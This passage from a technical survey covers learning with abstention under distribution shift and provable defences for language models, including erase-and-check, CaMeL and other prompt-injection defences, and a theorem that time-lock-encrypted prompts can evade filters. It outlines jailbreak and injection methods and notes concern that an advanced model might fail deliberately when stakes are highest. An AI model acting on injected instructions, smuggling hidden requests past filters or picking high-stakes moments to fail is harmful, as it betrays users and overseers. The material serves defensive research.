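Goldwasser and others gave similar methods for labels close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. These methods repair the answer for one input at a time. Another of their methods replaces the whole model when the correct labels are close to a combination of a few parities. It queries the suspect model to find those parities and builds a new classifier from them, so none of the planted flaws carry over. All of these methods need a rule that derives the correct label of one input from the labels of random others, and nobody knows such a rule for photographs or ordinary text.

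## Learners that may decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs

The guarantees against altered inputs have so far all covered a perturbation set that the defender fixes in advance. Attackers don't have to stay inside that set. People who post banned explicit images, for instance, get past detectors by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture, a change far outside the usual l_p balls. Inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 is first used on scans of COVID-19 patients. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation set and allows any test inputs. In return, the learner may abstain on some inputs, and it receives the unlabelled test inputs before choosing which ones to abstain on.

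### Why the learner needs both

Suppose inputs are points in the plane, and the class consists of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The training data contain only (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1. The classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both fit these data perfectly, but they give opposite labels to (0, 1) and to (0, −1). If every test input is one of these last two points, any answer that is right for one classifier is wrong for the other. A learner that must always answer therefore has an error of at least 1/2 for one of the classifiers, however many training examples it receives. The only safe choice is to abstain on both unfamiliar points. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses four points of this kind.

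Being allowed to abstain is not enough if the learner must choose where to abstain before it sees the test inputs. Suppose the correct classifier is an interval rule and all 1,000 training examples are negative. The interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. The learner must either abstain in every gap, which means declining nearly all ordinary inputs, or risk an attacker putting every test input into a gap where it answers.

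Given 1,000 test inputs, the learner can abstain in the gaps that contain more than ten of them and answer −1 everywhere else. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors. If nobody has tampered with the test inputs, each gap contains about one, and on average fewer than 1% of the inputs fall in gaps that contain more than ten.

### Two promises

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. In PQ learning, the name Goldwasser and colleagues gave this model, two statements must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

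Pr over x from Q [ x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε,

Pr over x from P [ x is not in S ] ≤ ε.

Here f is the correct classifier, which must belong to the class and stay the same between training and testing. P and Q may otherwise be unrelated.

The guarantee limits abstentions on P, even though the user cares about the test distribution Q, because no learner can be guaranteed to answer on inputs unlike its training data. The limit on P still implies one on Q. If the learner abstains on at most ε of P, and an attacker can turn P into Q by replacing 30% of the inputs, the learner abstains on at most 30% + ε of Q.

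### Rejectron

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for other members of the class that fit the training data as well as h does but disagree with h on the test inputs.

1. Choose a member h of the class that makes no errors on the training set. Start by accepting every input.
2. Among the members that agree with h on the whole training set, find the member c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
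3. If these make up more than a share ε of the test set, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on all inputs still accepted.

Step 2 takes a single run of ordinary error minimization on an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite of h's label. Because of the extra copies, one training error outweighs errors on all the accepted test inputs, so the minimizer disagrees with h on as many of those inputs as it can without making a training error.

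The correct classifier f is always among the candidates in step 2, because it also fits the training set. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. This bounds the errors on the test set, wherever the test inputs come from.

To bound the abstentions, note that every round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The set S thus depends on at most about 1/ε members of the class, which can produce only about n^(d/ε) different patterns of abstention on the data, where d is the VC dimension. Rejectron never abstains on a training example. If S left out a share r of P, all n training examples would fall inside it with probability at most (1 − r)^n, so r is unlikely to exceed the order of

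d log n / (εn).

Setting this equal to ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε and the abstention rate on P at most ε, for

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10 and ten million examples of each kind, the error is at most 2.3% and the learner abstains on at most 1.2% of ordinary inputs. The error in ordinary learning is far smaller, on the order of d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable for some classes.

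A similar bound covers an attacker who knows the training data, h and the algorithm, and can replace any number of test inputs. Errors and abstentions on inputs the attacker left unchanged each stay below a fraction ε of the test set, where the errors are counted over all inputs. The assumption that f fits perfectly matters more. If the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that the error and abstention rates both stay below 3.5%.

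### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and tested them on two sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half came from an attacker who found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted it 3,000 times, each time with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. In the second set, the other half was capital letters.

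In place of the full algorithm, they trained a second model to tell test images from training images, and abstained on the images that most clearly belonged to the test set. In both experiments, a suitable cut-off gave low error on the test set and few abstentions on ordinary letters.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain using only training data. It did well on the set with capitals, with an error of 0.81% after abstaining on 45.89% of the images. On the attacker's set it abstained on 24.04% and had an error of 76.78%. That error is too high for a set in which half the images are ordinary letters, so it probably covers only the attacker's images. SelectiveNet processes each image separately, so it cannot detect that a set contains thousands of near-copies.

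The shortcut succeeded partly because the task was easy. In the four-point example, every linear classifier through the origin gives (0, 1) and (0, −1) opposite labels, so none can separate both from the training points. *Beyond Perturbations* has still led to practical work, including *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that imitate an expert over many steps.

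### Making it efficient

Step 2 of Rejectron requires a learner that minimizes errors on arbitrarily labelled data, which is intractable even for linear classifiers. Kalai and Kanade replaced it with a weaker subroutine, a reliable learner, which finds a classifier that has almost no false positives and misses only slightly more positives than the best classifier with no false positives.

The algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs into two slices by the label the classifier gives them, +1 or −1. Within each slice, it repeatedly trains the reliable learner to flag test inputs without flagging training inputs, and abstains on whatever the learner flags. Slicing fixes the problem in the four-point example because the +1 slice contains (1, 0) and only one of the two unfamiliar points, and a line through the origin can separate those.

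Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner can be turned into an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning therefore appears to be harder than ordinary learning. Rules that require several conditions to hold at once are easy to learn in the ordinary sense, but an efficient PQ learner for them could also be used to learn any "or" of such rules, and whether that can be done efficiently has been an open problem for decades.

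In 2024, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed what looked like an easier goal, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). The learner receives the same data but either rejects the whole test set or returns a classifier with error at most ε on Q. It must accept with high probability when Q equals P. They found efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and other classes when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve, with no assumption about the test inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives PQ learners for known training distributions.

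Without such an assumption, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves this by turning any TDS learner into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier meets both promises with no abstentions. If it tends to reject, it can distinguish a set of m inputs drawn from Q from a set of m inputs drawn from P. As inputs from Q replace those from P one at a time, the chance of acceptance drops by a constant in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by the order of 1/m. This gives a test that identifies, slightly better than chance, which distribution a single input came from.

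Combining many such tests splits the inputs into regions. The new learner uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the TDS learner accepts, and abstains in regions where nearly all inputs come from Q. It can give any answer in regions where nearly all inputs come from P, because few test inputs fall there.

Since PQ learning of linear classifiers was already known to be hard, TDS learning of them is hard too. An efficient algorithm would also learn intersections of many halfspaces, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently even for two. Efficient learning therefore requires assumptions about the training distribution or some other help for the learner.

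Klivans and colleagues found that linear classifiers can be learned in this setting if the learner may request correct labels for points of its choice before it sees the test set. The learner requests labels for random points in all directions, flips the sign of those labelled −1, and averages the results. This average lies roughly in the direction of the true weights. The learner answers only where the estimated score is far from zero, then rescales the remaining data and repeats. With high probability every answer it gives is correct, so it doesn't need unlabelled test inputs. However, somebody must be able to label arbitrary points, which is a problem for photographs because most such points would be meaningless static.

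### Attackers who inject inputs into a stream

PQ learning starts from clean training data, but in the model that Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced in 2023, the learner has only a stream of T inputs. Some are drawn from a fixed clean distribution, and an attacker injects the others. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then sees its correct label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. A wrong answer always counts against the learner, while an abstention does so only if the input is clean. A processor that guesses a program's next branch to work ahead fits this model, since by abstaining it loses only the time that a correct guess would have saved.

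If a learner must answer every input, an attacker can defeat it even when it only has to learn a threshold on a line. The attacker keeps submitting the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be. If the threshold is random, the learner is wrong half the time.

A learner that knows the clean distribution can do much better by tracking the probability that a clean input falls in this range. While that probability is above 1/T, where T is the number of inputs, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of the range, so every mistake at least halves the probability. Once the probability is below 1/T, the learner abstains on inputs in the range. With a million inputs, it makes at most about 20 mistakes and, on average, abstains on no more than one clean input.

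Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extended this to any class of VC dimension d. Let ρ_k be the probability that the remaining candidates can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. Their learner tracks

ρ_0 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + ... + β^d ρ_d.

This sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1. Every mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. With β = T, d = 10 and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two clean inputs. The 2023 bound grew with d² instead of d.

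A learner can do much worse when it doesn't know the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some class of VC dimension 1, such a learner's mistakes and clean abstentions over T inputs must total at least the order of √T. Their attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks and draws the inputs in each block from a different set of about √T points, one of which has the label +1. Only one block, picked at random, is clean, and the learner can't tell which from the data. An abstention counts only if it falls in the clean block, which has a probability of about 1/√T. An answer of −1 is wrong with about the same probability until the positive point appears. Over T inputs, either choice therefore leads to a total of the order of √T.

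Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner that handles an unknown clean distribution for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. Its mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs both grow roughly like T^(3/4). Edelman and Goel had reached T^(2/3) for linear classifiers in the plane. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues achieved the best possible rates against this kind of attacker, up to a constant factor. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, their learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs.

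Balancing the two gives √(dT) of each, which is about 3,200 for a million inputs and d = 10 if the hidden constants are 1. The rates are essentially the same when the learner never sees the labels of inputs on which it abstained. Against attackers who react to the learner's answers, comparable guarantees exist only for more structured classes, such as linear classifiers.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

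Many published defences try to detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this gains little, because any detector that is robust at radius r yields a classifier that never abstains and is robust at radius r/2. A detector is robust at radius r around x if it labels x correctly and, at every input within r of x, either gives that label or abstains.

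Given an altered version z of an input x, the classifier uses the detector's answer if there is one. Otherwise it searches within r/2 of z for any input on which the detector answers, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because x itself is within r/2 of z. Any input it finds lies within r of x, by the triangle inequality, and the detector never gives a wrong label there. The search may take exponential time, but it needs no extra training data.

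Tramèr applied this theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an l_2 radius of 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% at 1.45 without abstaining. The best classifier had 30% at that radius. A weak evaluation is a much more likely explanation than a breakthrough of that size. Weak evaluations can't inflate the results of certified methods, and those results matched the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% at an l_infinity radius of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that radius.

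PQ learning does not contradict this theorem, because Tramèr's reduction does not apply to it. Tramèr's detector is fixed before the attack and has to be right about every point in the ball, whereas Rejectron chooses S after seeing the test inputs and guarantees only that few of those inputs get wrong answers. S may contain many points that h mislabels, as long as few test inputs are among them, and Tramèr's search could find one of these points and return a wrong label. If an attacker sends many inputs to a region of such points, the test set changes and Rejectron removes the region from S.

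The PQ guarantee is also much weaker for a single input. With 10,000 test inputs and an error bound of 1%, it allows up to 100 wrong answers, so an attacker who needs only one success can hide one malicious input among ordinary ones.

### What abstention costs

An attacker can always make the learner abstain on inputs the attacker controls. This does little harm if those inputs are the attacker's own uploads, and PQ learning limits the effect on everyone else's inputs. It is a serious problem if the attacker can alter other people's inputs, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, because a car whose classifier abstains on the sign still has to act. A TDS learner is more vulnerable, because tampering with part of a test set may lead it to reject the whole set.

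PQ learning also does not penalize abstaining on an unfamiliar input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) imposes a fixed penalty for each abstention, so the learner has to weigh abstaining against the risk of an error. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions may fall mostly on groups that are underrepresented in the training data. In such cases they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all.

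The learner needs a large batch of unlabelled test inputs, for some classes at least on the order of d/ε² of them. A website can check a day's uploads together and remove some afterwards, but a system that must respond to each input immediately can't wait for a batch. For a neural network with millions of weights, d is so large that Rejectron's bound would require trillions of examples to guarantee an error of even a few per cent.

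## Language models: guarantees against malicious text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Malicious text can reach it in two ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model complies despite being trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while it works for an honest user.

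The certificates for images cover small changes, which have no obvious counterpart in text. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly. The number of edited tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while adding a paragraph of nonsense after a request may leave its meaning intact. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that a malicious user doesn't need to keep the change small and can add text longer than the request itself. Earlier certificates for text don't cover such attacks, because they were mostly limited to minor edits, such as swapping words for listed synonyms.

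There is also no formula for "harmful". A test photograph has one correct class out of ten, but whether an answer does harm depends on what it means and who will use it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification often can't handle such properties.

Most heuristic defences, whether they retrain the model or screen its input, have failed against attackers who adapt to them. One of the two guarantees below applies to a filter in front of the language model and the other to the software around it, so neither requires proving anything about the model itself.

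### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a procedure by Kumar and colleagues, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker may add up to d tokens to a harmful prompt. The procedure deletes up to d tokens from the incoming prompt in every way that could undo such an addition. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

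To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P and an attacker adds at most d tokens to P. One of the deletions removes exactly the added tokens and leaves P. Because the filter flags P, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt.

The certified rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked, so measuring it requires no attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2, an open language model that Kumar and colleagues instructed to classify prompts, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. These rates hold for every d and for additions anywhere in the prompt, but the number of checks depends on d and on where additions are allowed.

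If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of the prompt, the procedure needs 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each possible length of the addition. If the attacker can insert a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, an input of 100 tokens needs 1,811 checks. With two such blocks, it needs more than a million. If the attacker can scatter up to 20 tokens over the input, there are about 7 × 10^20 subsets to delete, which is too many to check.

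The procedure rejects a prompt if any check flags it, so more checks mean more false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts, and 1,811 checks would reject practically all of them. The measured rates are much lower because the remainders of one prompt are similar and the filter tends to classify them the same way. For additions at the end, the procedure accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For a block inserted anywhere, DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% with d = 30, probably because its training data included safe prompts with tokens deleted. Llama 2 became too slow and too inaccurate beyond 12 tokens.

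DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt. It took no longer for blocks of up to 30 tokens, presumably because the test prompts were short. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds with d = 2 and 28 seconds with d = 6.

Erase-and-check needs the right answer on only one of the altered copies, while randomized smoothing needs it on most of them. One is enough because the guarantee only has to cover harmful requests being mistaken for safe ones, since hardly anyone would disguise a safe request as a harmful one. Kumar and colleagues found that using this asymmetry gives much better certificates than smoothing.

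They also tried faster versions without a full guarantee. In their tests, checking a random 30% of the remainders caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. But the one remainder that the proof relies on has only a 30% chance of being checked, so most of these detections depend on the filter also flagging other remainders, which a better attack might prevent.

The full guarantee is narrow too. It covers text added to a request but not rewording of the request itself, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. It also depends on which requests the filter recognises as harmful. The 120 test prompts came from the same collection as DistilBERT's training prompts. Even for new prompts from that collection, 120 successes out of 120 show only that the true success rate is at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence.

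### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the text

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools to send emails, make payments or change files. In this setting the user is honest, but text written by someone else could control what the agent does. In 2025, Debenedetti and others proposed CaMeL, a system that prevents this without making the model itself more robust. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a version of the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison had proposed earlier.

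CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that carries out the request. It never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarizes information from it, but it can't use any tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest meeting notes to be sent to Maria. The privileged model might write:

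notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this text", notes)
send_email("Maria", summary)

An interpreter then runs the program. The notes may contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model can only return text, which the interpreter stores in the variable "summary". The program has only one command to send an email, to Maria, and nothing in the notes can add another.

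This protects the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. The data flow needs separate protection, because a program may have to take a recipient or an amount from untrusted text. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the capability lists where the value came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities of all the arguments against a policy, such as one that allows private data to be sent only to people who may read it.

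Peters-Gill and colleagues formalize this guarantee as control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, based on the values that earlier steps return. A system has control-flow integrity if every plan it can follow depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. CaMeL aims to provide this and to enforce a given policy on every tool call. Both are meant to hold however long or clever the malicious text is, even if the quarantined model fails to resist it.

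### What the guarantee leaves open

Untrusted text can still be false. The notes may make a summary misleading, and if the program contains an "if" statement, they may determine which branch runs. The attacker can choose only among branches that the privileged model wrote, but one of these may suit the attacker.

The plan itself can also let malicious text control what the system does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection. One task is to follow the instructions in a file exactly. With the policy checks switched off, the privileged model twice wrote a loop that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded even though the system kept to its plan.

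The guarantee also depends on the interpreter being correct. CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking catches every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret number is large. If the variable stays the same, that also reveals something about the number, but CaMeL misses this because it marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it.

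Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which such gaps can't occur. Every value carries a label, and they proved a property called noninterference for all programs in the language, including those that a model writes and runs on the fly. For untrusted data, noninterference means roughly that changing the data can't alter the probability of any result labeled as trusted. The proof ignores what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the language model.

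Some tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file, are impossible under strict noninterference, so the language lets a program declare an untrusted value trustworthy. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from a task in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Preventing this would require someone to judge whether the payment request is genuine, which cannot be determined from a record of where the data came from. Garby and colleagues report that three other systems, including CaMeL, failed on the same kind of case or on runs that the benchmark wrongly counts as successful attacks.

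### The cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 tasks for an office, banking, travel or messaging assistant, and combines them with malicious instructions to make 949 attacked versions. CaMeL takes more computation than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task with GPT-4o.

Policy checks can reduce task completion more than the fixed plan does. In the banking tests, CaMeL without policy checks completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 of 48 with another. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 for each model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Garby and colleagues' own agent did about as well as CaMeL without policies, although its checks were always on. They also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs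 a tool that an ordinary plan for the task would never use, so the fixed plan should be enough to stop it and only the other 47 really test the policies.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and other defences on 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on local hardware. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that ordinary code then enforces. The table gives averages over the 15 models and the number of successful attacks out of 13,935.

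| Defence | Tasks solved without attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Small models make mistakes when they write security rules, and in the first three defences a mistake can let an attack through. In CaMeL, a mistake usually stops the program from running. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. CaMeL is therefore safe but often useless with weak models, and much of its token use comes from repeated attempts to repair programs.

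CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, doesn't let the model write any rules. The model lists all the actions that change something, such as payments and emails, before it reads any untrusted text. Code then allows an action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount, object and destination, or if the user confirms the action. Malicious text can't add or redirect an action, whatever the model does. The zero in the table follows from this design, so the experiment mainly tests whether the code implements it correctly.

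CapLite's limits follow from the same rule. It can't go through a list of records and act on each one, and it has to ask the user whenever a recipient appears only in a file. It also doesn't protect the wording of messages or of the final answer. Xu and colleagues therefore left out 20 of the 949 attacked versions, because those attacks are only meant to plant a sentence in the answer.

CaMeL lowers task success less with stronger models, which are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

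### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

A team of agents can lack a security guarantee even if each agent has one. In many systems, a main agent delegates work to other agents, which treat its messages as user requests. If a message contains text from a file, the receiving agent's privileged model treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that nearly any team with access to untrusted data can lose control-flow integrity in this way, even if every agent runs CaMeL. The proof assumes only that an agent can be asked to pass on a tool's output.

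Their repair splits each message into instructions, which go to the privileged model, and data, which travel separately as variables that the model can't see. The data keep their capabilities, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. The repair lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

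GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any protection. As Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, this isn't evidence of general robustness, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and attacks in other tests have succeeded against every leading model. Once models resist the standard attacks, attack success rates on AgentDojo can't measure what a guarantee adds.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance with a branch for every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Policies are of little use for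 checking clicks, because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen, so the guarantee covers only the control flow. Foerster and colleagues expect any protection against false data in this setting to be probabilistic.

### A limit on filters

CaMeL is designed for trusted users, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks. The usual defense against jailbreaks is a filter outside the model, like the one in erase-and-check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such filters can't work for every model. If innocent prompts are varied and the filter must accept nearly all of them, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

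The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Nobody knows a shortcut without the two prime factors of n, and the steps can't run in parallel. The puzzle's creator chose the factors p and q, so they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With n = 35, r = 2 and t = 10, that remainder is 16, and 2^16 leaves the remainder 16 after division by 35, the same result as squaring ten times. For a realistic n and a billion squarings, the shortcut takes only a few thousand steps.

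The construction encrypts the harmful request with the solution of such a puzzle, so that the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. If it uses these bits instead, the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The constructed model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

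The constructed model is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, and no developer would deliberately build a model that decodes hidden requests. The theorem rules out a filter that works for all models, but a particular model could still have a good filter. The theorem is also consistent with erase-and-check, which guarantees only that adding text to a prompt won't hide it if the filter would have flagged the original.

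Several designs escape the theorem:

- A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that one could then use the filter's model instead, and that somebody would have to make sure the filter itself is safe. In two further versions of the theorem, extra time doesn't help, but there the model has to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.
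- A safeguard inside the model, or one that can inspect the model's internal computation, isn't an outside filter. The theorem doesn't show that such a safeguard would work, only that it remains possible.
- A service that accepts a small set of fixed requests, or abstains on most unfamiliar ones, doesn't have to let varied prompts through.
- A system like CaMeL doesn't need to recognise malicious text, because it restricts what the text can cause.

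This theorem doesn't apply to filters that check the model's answers instead of the prompts, but Ball and colleagues proved a similar one for answers. For some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires a kind of harm that is hard to compute from the answer, since otherwise the filter could test for it.

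### Can anyone write down what "safe" means?

Whether safety can be guaranteed therefore depends largely on whether it has a formal definition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and others argued for AI systems that come with a proof of safety. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model.

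A proof of this kind is only as good as its first two parts. The participants in the 2025 workshop could not agree on a definition of safety. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the same act, such as a robot spilling water, can be a nuisance in a laboratory and a disaster in the home of someone who needs care. "The car never exceeds the speed limit" is easy to formalize, but "bad things do not happen" is not. The report treats developing a language for context-dependent specifications as an open research problem.

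The work on agents suggests that partial specifications are already useful. For example, a program can enforce the formal rule "no payment to an account that the user did not name" without any theory of harm. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run. Such rules work when the harm is an action that code can observe, but nobody has a comparable rule for harm that lies in what an answer means, as with dangerous instructions.

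The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process yields a system with some property, such as honesty, given enough data, computing power and time. Other evidence would then have to show that real training comes close enough to this ideal. This approach falls between full formal verification, which the team thinks may be too hard to achieve, and relying only on tests of current models, which it thinks may be too weak as evidence.

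UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists open questions about worst-case robustness. They include whether a model that checks its own answers is provably safe on more inputs than an adversarially trained one, and whether learning theory can bound the remaining probability of a jailbreak. Erase-and-check gives such a bound for text added to a known kind of request, since the 120 test prompts imply a failure rate of at most 2.5%. A bound for arbitrary rewording would need a perturbation set that contains every way of asking for the same thing. It would also need a proof technique that works for models with billions of weights, for which bounds based on the VC dimension are useless. The institute suggests compression bounds, the type of argument behind the first improper robust learner.

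Another question on the agenda is how much new data, or how large a change to the weights, would provably rule out a harmful prompt found after a model's release, without retraining the model from scratch. Two further questions are how many malicious examples in a prompt it takes to force a given error rate, and whether theory can limit the severity of errors as well as their number. An error count alone does not distinguish a typing mistake in a hospital discharge note from a hundredfold overdose.

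Severity matters because guarantees from learning theory usually allow a system to fail in a small share ε of cases. UK AISI's alignment team worries that a sufficiently advanced model could choose those cases and fail only when the stakes are highest. In its agenda, the team therefore asks for ways to restrict what a system can do in those cases.
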